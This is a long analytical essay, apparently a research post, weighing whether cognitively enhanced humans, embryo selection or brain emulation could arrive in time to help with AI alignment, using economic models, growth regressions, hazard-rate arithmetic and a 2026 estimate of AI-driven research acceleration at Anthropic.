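In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's idea by looking at which earlier papers physicists cited in their most influential work. Most were by other eminent physicists, whereas his idea implied that many would be by little-known people. The Coles concluded that a small minority of scientists produces most of the work that matters, and suggested that science might progress as fast with fewer scientists. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues found a similar citation pattern across several fields in 2010.

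The tests are good evidence of whose papers leading scientists use, but weaker evidence of whose work those scientists depend on. Physicists rarely cite the technician who built an instrument or the person who measured a constant they found in a handbook. They may also cite a famous scientist for an idea that an unknown person had first.

Having fewer scientists could also mean losing important work. If one researcher in twenty does such work but nobody can tell in advance which one, removing half of the researchers at random would, on average, remove half of the important work. Ability tests can reduce this uncertainty, as the Olympiad results show, but most of the high scorers didn't become research mathematicians. A programme may have to enhance hundreds of people for ten of them to make major discoveries.

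### When one weak link can ruin the rest

In 1986 a single faulty seal, called an O-ring, led to the destruction of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993. In its simplest form, a product requires n tasks, and worker i does their task properly with probability q_i. The chance that the whole product works is:

q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n

If ten workers each have a 95% chance of doing their task correctly, and the product works only if all ten do, it works 60% of the time. Replacing one of them with a perfect worker raises this to 63%. Improving all ten from 95% to 96% raises it more, to 66%.

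The model also implies that the best workers should work together, so it doesn't necessarily count against small enhanced groups. Suppose ten workers each do their task correctly 99% of the time and ten others do so 90% of the time. If two teams each have five of each kind, each team succeeds 56% of the time. If the best ten form their own team, it succeeds 90% of the time and the other team 35%, for 12% more successes in total. Anomaly and Jones (2020) draw the same lesson from Kremer in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*, that pairing the best workers with each other is exceptionally important.

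An enhanced minority could therefore be very useful in O-ring work if its members filled all the important jobs in one project, and much less useful if they were scattered across projects. But the model is about reliability and doesn't account for problems that most people can't solve at all. It also describes some research badly, because nine mathematicians who fail to prove a theorem don't spoil the proof found by a tenth.

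#### Cooperation between able people

Anomaly and Jones argue more generally that people benefit from having intelligent neighbours. Some of their best evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. In four experiments, pairs with a higher average IQ cooperated more, and the result was statistically significant in three.

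In one of the experiments, students took an IQ test and came back on another day to play a repeated game. Without telling them, the experimenters paired above-average scorers with each other and below-average scorers with each other. In some versions, the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted four rounds on average. The high-scoring pairs were much more likely to reach full cooperation. Anomaly and Jones stress that the result is about pairs, and that clever people aren't nicer as a rule.

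If that is right, an enhanced person surrounded by ordinary people would get little of this benefit. If one person in ten thousand is enhanced and people meet at random, two enhanced people will meet in only one of every 100 million meetings. But researchers don't choose colleagues at random. If 800 enhanced people joined a field of 1,000 unenhanced researchers, both people would be enhanced in about a fifth of all possible pairs.

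A short game between students is very different from a treaty or a company. Anomaly and Jones also compare average IQ between countries, but those tables are disputed and many entries come from small or unrepresentative samples. International school tests are better evidence because large samples of pupils answer the same questions.

### Top performers and basic skills in 50 countries

The most direct comparison of the few and the many comes from Hanushek and Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*. They asked whether a country's economy benefits more from a small group of "rocket scientists" or from basic education for all. They combined the results of international school tests held between 1964 and 2003 and put them on a common scale. They then calculated two figures for each of 50 countries:

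- The share of pupils with basic skills, meaning a score no more than 1 SD below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The median country had 86%, and the range was from 18% in Peru to 97% in Japan and the Netherlands.
- The share of top performers, meaning a score at least 1 SD above the OECD average. The median country had 5%, and the range was from under 0.1% in Colombia and Morocco to 22% in Taiwan.

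They used a regression to estimate how each figure was related to a country's annual growth in income per person from 1960 to 2000. The regression held the other figure constant, along with the country's income and years of schooling in 1960.

Both people with basic skills and top performers mattered for growth. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people with basic skills was associated with 0.3 points more growth a year, and the same rise in the share of top performers was associated with 1.3 points more. An extra top performer therefore seems to add between four and five times as much growth as an extra person with basic skills. But top performers are harder to produce. Countries differ much less in their share of top performers, and a more realistic rise of 2.5 points would add about 0.3 points of growth a year, the same as a 10-point rise in the share with basic skills.

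| Change in a country's pupils | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 points more with basic skills | 0.27 |
| 2.5 points more top performers | 0.32 |
| 10 points more top performers | 1.29 |
| 0.01 points more top performers (one person in 10,000) | 0.001 |

The last row applies the same estimate to an enhanced minority of one in ten thousand people worldwide, or about 800,000, and the effect is far too small to notice. If they all lived in one country of eight million, they would raise its share of top performers by 10 percentage points and its annual growth by 1.3 percentage points.

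However, that calculation is not a fair test of strong enhancement, because the regression counts someone at +5 SD the same as someone just above +1 SD. The result is evidence about a large class of competent engineers and managers, and can't show what a few hundred people of extraordinary ability would do.

#### Whether the few need the many

Hanushek and Woessmann also tested whether the two groups make each other more useful. In one of their estimates, top performers have twice as large an effect in a country where the share of people with basic skills is 10 percentage points above average. They suggest that new methods spread only if ordinary workers can use them.

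The evidence that the effects are complementary is fairly weak. The t-statistics, which measure how large an estimate is compared with its uncertainty, were 1.48 and 1.91 in the two versions of the test, and researchers usually want about 2. Hanushek and Woessmann called the effects complementary in the summary of an earlier version with the same title (2009), but in the 2012 summary they say only that the two groups have independent relationships with growth.

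They also suggest that basic education is a good way to find top performers. A country that teaches everyone to read and do arithmetic can choose its scientists from the whole population, an advantage that poorer countries lack in the Mathematical Olympiad. Educating everyone can therefore increase the number of top performers.

The benefit of top performers was larger in poorer countries, which could grow by copying existing technology. In a separate study of only OECD countries, Hanushek and Woessmann found that differences in basic skills explained more of the differences in growth than advanced skills did. Leading AI researchers can't copy a solution from a more advanced country, so the 50-country result is least informative about the kind of work they do, which limits its use for predicting progress in AI.

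#### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

A country with good test scores may grow quickly for some other reason, such as honest government, which could improve both its schools and its businesses. Growth could also raise test scores by funding better teachers. Many of the pupils tested were too young to have contributed much to growth before 2000, so their scores are only a rough guide to the skills of the people working then.

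Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule out such explanations in several ways. When they used only tests held by 1984 to predict growth from 1980 to 2000, the relationship was stronger. They also looked at features of school systems that could affect growth through skills, such as external final exams, and got similar estimates. Among 15 OECD countries, those whose scores had improved also tended to see their growth improve.

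One check used data on more than 300,000 immigrants in the United States. Immigrants who went to school in a country with test scores one standard deviation higher earned about 14% more, relative to people from the same country who came to America before starting school. Because the comparison is within countries of origin, differences between national cultures or economies can't easily explain the result. But people who move as adults may differ from those who move as small children in ways that vary between countries.

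These checks make it fairly likely that skills increase growth, but they all used average scores, so the separate estimates for top performers and basic skills rest only on the ordinary regression. The two shares have a correlation of 0.73, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 50 countries. When Hanushek and Woessmann allowed for institutions, birth rates and tropical location, the effect of top performers hardly changed, while the effect of basic skills fell by almost two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. This might mean that basic skills matter less, or that they work partly by improving a country's institutions.

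### A small gain for everyone

Anders Sandberg has suggested that if everybody became 1% smarter, daily life would hardly change, but the economy might grow by a few percent and both technology and government might improve a little. People would make fewer costly mistakes, pay more tax and have more good ideas, and most of those benefits would go to others. He added that this could create a free-rider problem, because if an enhancing drug has side effects, each person may prefer that everyone else take it.

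This was a guess, and "1% smarter" has no exact meaning because IQ only ranks people. A rough check can treat it as one IQ point, or a fifteenth of an SD, and assume that a gain in IQ has the same effect as an equal gain in school test scores. Hanushek and Woessmann estimate that test scores 1 SD higher go with about 2 percentage points more growth a year, so one IQ point would add 0.13 percentage points. After twenty years the economy would be 2.7% larger. The immigrant result implies that if only one person gained a point, that person would earn only about 0.9% more.

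So Sandberg's "a few percent" is plausible, as is his view that society gains more than the individual. But Hanushek and Woessmann warn that the earnings and growth figures are very difficult to compare, and the growth figure could be too high if part of the correlation has another cause.

It is also unclear whether such growth would last. Hanson argued that smarter workers give a one-time rise in output. Hanushek and Woessmann calculated the effect of an increase of a quarter of an SD under two assumptions. If growth rises permanently, the gain is worth 6.2% of all income over the next 80 years. If the economy eventually returns to its old growth rate, the gain is worth 4.3%. The estimates are close because the return would take decades. Past data can't reliably show which assumption is right.

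### Which kinds of work depend on whom

The evidence is easier to reconcile if different kinds of work depend on people in different ways.

| Kind of work | What mostly determines the result | What a few much abler people could add |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem or finding a missing concept | The best attempt | Possibly everything, if nobody else could do it |
| Collecting data or testing a system on thousands of cases | Total effort | Little, unless they are many times faster |
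| Launching a rocket or running a very large computing project | The least reliable step | A lot if they fill the important jobs, and little if they are scattered |
| Keeping agreements and running honest institutions | How most people behave | Little outside their own group |
| Spreading a new technology through an economy | Skilled leaders and a competent workforce | Something, but only if other people can use what they introduce |

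In AI research, someone has an idea, engineers build it, a data centre runs it, and other people check the result. Suppose enhanced researchers are ten times as fast at having ideas and no faster at anything else. If ideas take 30% of a project's time, the whole project becomes only 37% faster. If they take 90%, it becomes more than five times as fast. In arguing for producing people who can solve the philosophical problems of alignment, Benson-Tilsen assumes a share close to 90%. At the companies that train the largest models, the share is probably closer to 30%, because engineering and computing take up so much of the work.

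## Whether enhanced people could go on to enhance or copy themselves

The calculations so far assume that each enhanced person gains ability only once and that the number of enhanced people stays fixed. But enhanced people could design a better enhancement for themselves or their children, and if someone learned to run a human brain as software, one enhanced person could be copied to make a million workers.

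*The biological intelligence explosion*, an online essay, describes how people could repeatedly enhance themselves. Genetic engineers would edit their own genes, think more clearly as a result, and so find better edits to make next. This is Good's loop with brains instead of machines. How far and how fast it goes depends on how much each cycle improves their thinking and how long each cycle takes.

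Let g be the first gain, in SDs, and let each later gain be r times the one before. After n cycles, the total gain is:

g × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

If r is below 1, the gains shrink each cycle and their total never exceeds g/(1 − r). If r is exactly 1, ability rises by the same amount each cycle. If r is above 1, the gains grow each cycle.

### A 25-year cycle and a two-year cycle

Suppose a genetic method adds 2 SD per generation, and the children need 25 years to grow up, train and produce the next version. Suppose a method for adults adds only 0.2 SD, but the researchers who use it can revise it every two years. Both gains are made up, and the one for adults is optimistic, since no such method exists.

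| Size of each gain | Method | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller than the last | Genetic | 0 | 2.0 SD | 3.6 SD |
| 20% smaller than the last | Adult | 0.7 SD | 0.9 SD | 1.0 SD |
| Same as the last | Genetic | 0 | 2.0 SD | 4.0 SD |
| Same as the last | Adult | 1.0 SD | 2.4 SD | 5.0 SD |
| 10% larger than the last | Genetic | 0 | 2.0 SD | 4.2 SD |
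| 10% larger than the last | Adult | 1.2 SD | 4.3 SD | 19.7 SD |

If gains stay the same size, the adult method needs to add only 0.16 SD (2.4 IQ points) per revision to keep up with a genetic method that adds 30 points per generation. If gains shrink by a fifth each time, the adult method levels off at 1 SD. The genetic method could eventually reach 10 SD, but would take about 250 years to get 90% of the way there.

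The 19.7 SD figure illustrates compounding and isn't a forecast. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for editing adult brains was 2 or 3 SD, and the growth in that row would stop at that limit within 20 years.

Using the same r for both methods also slightly understates the gains from the genetic one. If a gain of 0.2 SD makes the next gain 10% larger, a gain of 2 SD might make it 2.6 times as large (1.1¹⁰). The genetic total after 50 years would then be 7.2 SD. But the enhanced children would still contribute nothing for the first 25 years. One reply to the essay raises this objection and puts the delay at about 20 years. Repeated selection in the laboratory could fit many rounds of breeding into the first generation, but unenhanced researchers would be doing that work.

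A two-year cycle is probably too short for a method used on adults, because someone has to test each version on people. If each cycle consisted of a year of research and a year-long trial, researchers who thought ten times as fast would shorten it only from 2 years to 1.1, because the trial would still take a year.

Another advantage of enhancing adults is that a small group can recruit. A talented outsider could join after one treatment, whereas a genetic programme grows only through births.

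### When gains die out and when they compound

The main issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron.

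In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been 1,200 times as fast with the same average, because each cycle would have been shorter.

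Yudkowsky makes the same point about money. An investment that returns 1.001 times its value in an hour is far better than one that returns 100 times its value in a year, because reinvesting the hourly return for a year would multiply the money by more than 6,000.

He also describes how the gains could shrink with each round. In many computing problems, each equal step of improvement takes several times as much work as the last, so improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work. With 100 units of work, the improvement is log(100), or 4.61. Adding that to the work raises the improvement to 4.65, and another round barely changes it. In this scenario, genetic engineering and cloning fail too, and millions of von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one von Neumann would.

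Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely. Evolution worked by blind trial and error, yet each successive improvement to our ancestors' brains did not take ten times as long as the last. Evolution couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation, whereas researchers could use their own. He therefore expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help or to start improving very fast, with few cases in between. He counts genetically engineered people as a possible example of such a mind, but expects software to be much easier to improve than a brain, which he compares to "undocumented spaghetti code".

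The fossil record is reasonable evidence that brains somewhat better than ours are possible. It is much weaker evidence about r for living people, because evolution could change the skull, the birth canal and the blood supply along with the brain, and had hundreds of thousands of years to do it.

The essay on biological explosions accepts that bodies impose limits but puts them far above present ability. Its author first thought that a brain using ten times as much energy would be easy to supply, because food is now cheap. A commenter replied that such a brain would need ten times the blood flow, about twice the whole body's normal flow. The author conceded that blood flow, waste and heat could all be problems. Another commenter pointed out that Einstein's brain was physically much like everyone else's, so a great many Einsteins would need no redesign. That point seems right, and it suggests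 that the first few standard deviations are much safer to count on than an explosion.

A small group also has to do most of the research on enhancement for its feedback loop to work well. If enhanced people do 10% of that research and double their output, the field speeds up by only 10%.

### Reworking one's own habits of thought

The commenter who thought one person at +7 SD would probably be enough also described how a very able person could keep improving their own thinking without a laboratory. The person finds a better way to describe what happens in their mind, and practises until they can notice it with little effort. They can then see which thoughts helped to solve a problem and which were wasted, and train themselves to have more of the useful kind. Once they are good at this, they use the same method to improve the method itself. The commenter thought the effect would become much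 stronger from about +6.3 SD.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that people can do this to some extent and that more ability helps, but he doubted that the effect is so strong. He argued that reprogramming yourself is hard, and that passing on the benefits is a separate difficulty. He also saw no reason for a big change between +6 and +6.5, and asked whether the commenter had made that change up. The commenter said they more or less had, from a rough look at a few exceptional people, and later described a curve that gets steeper without a visible kink.

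Benson-Tilsen expects new abilities to appear at many levels, usually after weaker versions have appeared in less able people, so he wouldn't expect any one level to stand out. He does see an important difference between +5.5 and +7.5, because someone at +7.5 would probably be smarter than anyone who has ever lived and could have some thoughts that nobody has had before.

The commenter's best example, Einstein's discovery of general relativity, counts against the self-enhancement loop because, as they noted, Einstein didn't work on understanding or optimising his own mind. His career is evidence that a few people can be far more productive than the rest, not that they can improve their own minds. Better evidence will be hard to find, because the bell curve predicts only about one living person more than 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, and no test could identify them.

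The loop could still be real. Its cycles might take weeks rather than years, and trying it would cost almost nothing. But if Benson-Tilsen is right about sharing, most of the gains would benefit only the person who made them, whereas anyone could use a better drug or genetic predictor.

### Copying a person as software

Whole brain emulation means running a model of a particular person's brain on a computer, in enough detail for the model to think as that person does. Researchers would first have to learn how neurons behave by recording them in living brains. They would then preserve the person's brain and cut it into very thin slices, which the person would not survive. Finally, they would image the connections between the neurons and use the images to build the model.

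*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them for the same internal reasons. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would use the actual memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for research because the reason to copy an exceptional thinker is to get ideas they haven't written down yet.

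#### Hanson's argument

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) examines how cheap emulations, or "ems", would change an economy. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Each copy would cost only the hardware it ran on, so employers would have little reason to use the second-best worker. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, he put the number of people at a few hundred.

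Competition between copies would push wages down to within about a factor of four of hardware costs. The economy would double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

Copying people would give a few of them enormous influence without making any of them smarter. A million copies of one person above +5 SD would outnumber the 2,350 or so others at that level by more than 400 to one. Copying avoids much of the uncertainty about enhanced children, because the person chosen could already have shown that they are good at alignment research and want to do it. But the copies would all start with the same blind spots.

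Hanson doesn't expect emulated people to improve themselves much, because he thinks brains are too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* instead assumes that emulated people could modify their own minds, and that thinking fast with a modified mind would make them very powerful. If so, copying would also speed up enhancement, since an emulated person could try a change on a copy and see the result within days.

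#### Objections to the argument

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers choosing a tiny sample of humanity to copy would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He therefore thinks most of Hanson's social detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen. Hanson also expects workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours a day, so the two disagree mainly about how much ordinary human life would remain. If Caplan is right, the people who choose and own the copies would decide what the workforce does, and the person who was copied might have little say.

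In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan complains that Hanson tacitly treats ems as just as human as we are. This disagreement wouldn't affect how much work ems do, but it could affect who volunteers to be copied, because someone who doubts that the copy would be them has a good reason not to let anyone slice up their brain.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, and cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, about the limit with current connections between chips, an hour of work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the $200 charged by a senior professional. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million such chips worldwide at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips ran nothing else. A million copies would take 500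 times that many chips.

These figures assume a detailed model of every neuron. Even with the more efficient methods the memo allows for, running such a model would take 300 to 1,000 times as much computing as one estimate of what would match the brain's thinking. If researchers could cut the whole cost a thousandfold, an emulation would cost $40 an hour and existing chips could run two million of them. According to the memo, this might work for a few seconds of behaviour, but it probably wouldn't preserve how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months.

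A copied researcher would also need to be able to learn. Most models keep the strengths of the connections between neurons fixed, so an emulation built this way could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. Nobody knows the rules for how those connections change over days. Small chemical changes in the brain can alter memory and personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might be like someone on a powerful drug.

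Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That order now looks wrong, because AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has built even an emulated worm that can learn.

#### Brain scanning and simulation in 2026

The largest complete brain map is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how Google and the Janelia Research Campus mapped its brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. The table compares the fly with four other animals, mostly using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

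| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic movement, without learning |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with checking under way | A few behaviours, such as holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | The whole brain and nerve cord | Some circuits, such as those for feeding and grooming |
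| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex | Early tests of parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | Simplified neurons in human numbers, far below real speed |

Only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample have been fully checked for errors. Recording neurons' activity is even harder than mapping them, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

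In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had completely emulated a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, and used the emulation to drive a virtual body. It plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The model is an impressive use of the fly brain's wiring map, but a model can make a virtual fly walk without working as the fly's brain does. A few behaviours are therefore weak evidence of an emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

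A neuroscientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

Stanford's Digital Brain Project might help doctors treat brain disorders, but it wouldn't produce a copy of a person. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a model built from scans taken outside the skull while people watch, remember and describe scenes. These scans can't distinguish individual neurons. Collecting the data will take five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the model is feasible or useful.

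The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring that down to around $100 billion. The 2026 memo suggests that the scan alone could cost $4 billion with better microscopes, but scanning a brain in one year would require 16,000 of them, and AI would have to trace the neurons afterwards. In the human sample, people spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, which would come to 300 billion hours for a whole brain.

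According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a human emulation is probably a few decades away. A small enhanced group could plausibly shorten that time, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so 500 recruits would double the field. But the field mainly lacks good experimental data. Exceptional thinkers would help most if they found a cheaper way to collect it, and much less if they had to wait for thousands of microscopes.

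## Whether enhancement would arrive before AI does most of the research

A child conceived from a selected embryo in 2027 would probably start contributing to research between 2047 and 2052. Many people who work on AI expect AGI well before then, and if they are right, the child's ability will hardly matter. Whether enhancement comes too late depends on when each method could produce enhanced researchers, how soon AI does most of the research, and whether anyone can delay that.

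### Arrival dates

The table estimates when each method could first affect research if work starts in 2027. Each estimate adds the time to develop the method, the time it takes to work, and the time the enhanced person needs to master a field. The development times are rough guesses.

| Method | Development | Time to take effect | Learning the field | First contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs and tools | None | Days to months | None, for a working researcher | 2027 |
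| Embryo selection with current scores | None | 18 years | 2–7 years | 2047–2052 |
| Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm | 5–15 years | 18 years | 2–7 years | 2052–2067 |
| Gene editing or implants in adults | 10–25 years | 1–3 years | 0–2 years | 2038–2057 |
| Whole brain emulation | 20–40 years | None | None, if the person is already an expert | 2047–2067 |

Only the methods in the first two rows exist, and neither raises IQ by close to 30 points. Strong enhancement through embryos would therefore probably not affect research until the 2050s.

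Great ability might save a few years of study, but the early dates already include that saving. John von Neumann was publishing mathematics by age 19, and a child conceived in 2027 would reach that age in about 2047.

The guess for implants is based partly on Benson-Tilsen's view that each tenfold increase in the number of connections could take several years. He thinks a major effect would need a million or more connections. Reaching that number from current implants would take at least two tenfold increases, and surgeons would then have to show that the implant makes healthy people think better.

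### The chance that there is still time

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for AGI is h every year, the chance of getting through t years without AGI is:

(1 − h)^t

At an annual hazard rate of 10%, the chance of 20 years without AGI is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 5%, it is 36%. The table gives the chance for several rates and for periods roughly as long as the methods above would take.

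| Years without AGI | 2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (earliest adult method) | 80% | 57% | 31% | 9% |
| 20 (embryo selected now) | 67% | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 30 (stronger embryo method) | 55% | 21% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 45% | 13% | 1.5% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI arriving, and this uncertainty makes a late arrival more likely than an average rate would suggest. Someone who thinks 5% and 20% a year are equally likely should put the chance of 20 years without AGI at 18.5%, nearly all of it from the 5% case. Using the average rate of 12.5% would give only 7%.

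But enhanced people could arrive before AGI and still find little left to do in AI research, the field they were meant to change. AI may take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success.

### Benson-Tilsen's reply to "too late"

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen answered the objection that genetic methods are too slow. He concedes that they would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be very confident that it will. He argues that even people who consider AGI that soon likely should value a method that might save the world later.

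Suppose enhanced people would find a way to remove the danger from AGI 50 years from now, and more work today could bring that forward to year 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those two dates:

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

At a hazard rate of 5%, the reduction is 12.9% − 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, which Benson-Tilsen considers an extremely aggressive forecast, it is about 1 percentage point. Even a 1-point reduction matters a great deal if the alternative is that everyone dies.

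The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AGI would certainly be fatal without the enhanced people and that they would certainly prevent this. If AGI has a 50% chance of being fatal without them, and they have a 30% chance of preventing it, the benefit falls to 0.8 percentage points at a 5% hazard rate and 0.14 points at 10%. Assuming that the extra work brings success forward by ten years is also generous. If it did so by only one year, from year 41 to year 40, the benefit at a 5% hazard rate would be 0.6 points even if both certainties held.

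The answer also depends heavily on the hazard rate. At 20% a year, moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 adds only 0.01 percentage points, but for the person who is split evenly between 5% and 20%, it adds 2.6 points. If the hazard rate is 25% for five years and then falls to 3% because current methods stop producing progress, the benefit is about 2 points, even though AGI has a 76% chance of arriving in the first five years. So people who expect AGI soon can still accept much of Benson-Tilsen's reply, as long as they think AGI might take a very long time if it doesn't come soon.

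Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons to doubt that AGI is close. He thinks today's AI got most of its abilities by copying what people had written, so its rapid progress is weak evidence about whether it can form good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up coding much more than it speeds up the research that matters most.

The first reason has become weaker. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that make their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. Learning this way isn't copying in any ordinary sense. The second reason is harder to dismiss, and the evidence on it from 2026 is mixed.

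He also makes an argument about where an extra person can do the most good, asking whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up human enhancement. A field that small probably has easy gains left. But the comparison only favours enhancement if the third person's work has a reasonable chance of producing results in time, which the objection denies.

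### Would adult methods be faster?

Enhancing adults avoids the wait for children to grow up, and it can start with people who already know the field. Benson-Tilsen agrees that adult methods would therefore be better if they worked soon. He doubts they will without funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he would probably join an effort funded at that level.

His main reason is that geneticists already have the data they need, from living people. To test a treatment for the adult brain, researchers would have to give it to a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single data point, and practice at the tests could distort the result. Animal trials could show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would improve human thinking. A method that needed ten two-year rounds of revision would take 20 years.

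Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost many of the connections and much of the flexibility of childhood, and the processes that compensate for small disturbances in a growing brain have stopped. Even if an adult treatment worked, the person might need years to develop the new ways of thinking it made possible. Genetic methods also have a commercial advantage over brain surgery, which few healthy people would pay for. The same genetic technology can reduce the risk of disease, and millions of families already use IVF.

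These are good reasons to think an adult method is less likely to work, but it could still be the better bet because it would be ready sooner. Suppose an adult method would take 15 years and an embryo method 30, and either would have the same effect on research if it worked. At a hazard rate of 10%, the adult method is the better bet if it is at least 21% as likely to work as the embryo method. At 5%, it has to be at least 46% as likely. Benson-Tilsen's preference for embryos therefore makes more sense given his own AGI timelines than it would for someone who expects AGI soon.

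AI could also change the comparison by speeding up biology. If it cut ten years of laboratory work to one, the embryo method would still take 21 years, because the children would still need 20 years to grow up. An adult method that now needs ten years of laboratory work and five years of trials would take six years. People who expect AI to accelerate science the most therefore have the strongest reason to prefer adult methods, though they also expect to have the least time to develop them.

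### How much human ability still adds

The human share of research is the part of research output that still depends on human thinking rather than on AI. As this share falls, enhancing people may add less to research, depending on whether AI can do the remaining human work.

Suppose AI does 90% of the work, and enhancement doubles the output of a tenth of the human researchers. Human output then rises by 10%. If an extra hour of AI work is as good as an extra hour of human work, total output rises by only 1%, because people were producing a tenth of it.

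Now suppose that AI cannot choose experiments or judge their results well, so people still do both. Human judgement then limits total output, because any extra experiments AI ran would be wasted without someone to choose them. Increasing that judgement by 10% can raise total output by up to 10%, though the gain could be smaller if computing power ran short.

| Human share of research | Gain if AI can replace people | Gain if human judgement is the bottleneck |
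|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | Up to 10% |
| 10% | 1% | Up to 10% |
| 1% | 0.1% | Up to 10% |

If enhancement made a tenth of researchers ten times as productive, human research output would rise by 90%. With people doing 10% of the research, total output would rise by 9% if AI can replace them and by up to 90% if it can't.

People who agree that AI will do 99% of the work can therefore still disagree by a factor of 100 about how much enhanced researchers would add. Those who expect enhancement to matter late in the process must assume that the last 1% is work only people can do, and that more able people do it much better.

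### How much of the research AI does in 2026

#### The pace at Anthropic

The best measurement of how much AI speeds up AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

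These figures give a crude estimate of the human share of progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress, and humans account for about 60%. Doubling the output of a tenth of the researchers would then add 6% to the pace if AI can replace people.

The human share could be anywhere from 93% to 48%, because METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. When METR included models from other companies, its estimate fell to 1.4 times, which implies a human share of 77%. I also counted everything that extra computing power achieved as part of the human share, so these figures probably overstate what human thinking contributes.

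According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The result still surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

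#### Code and judgement

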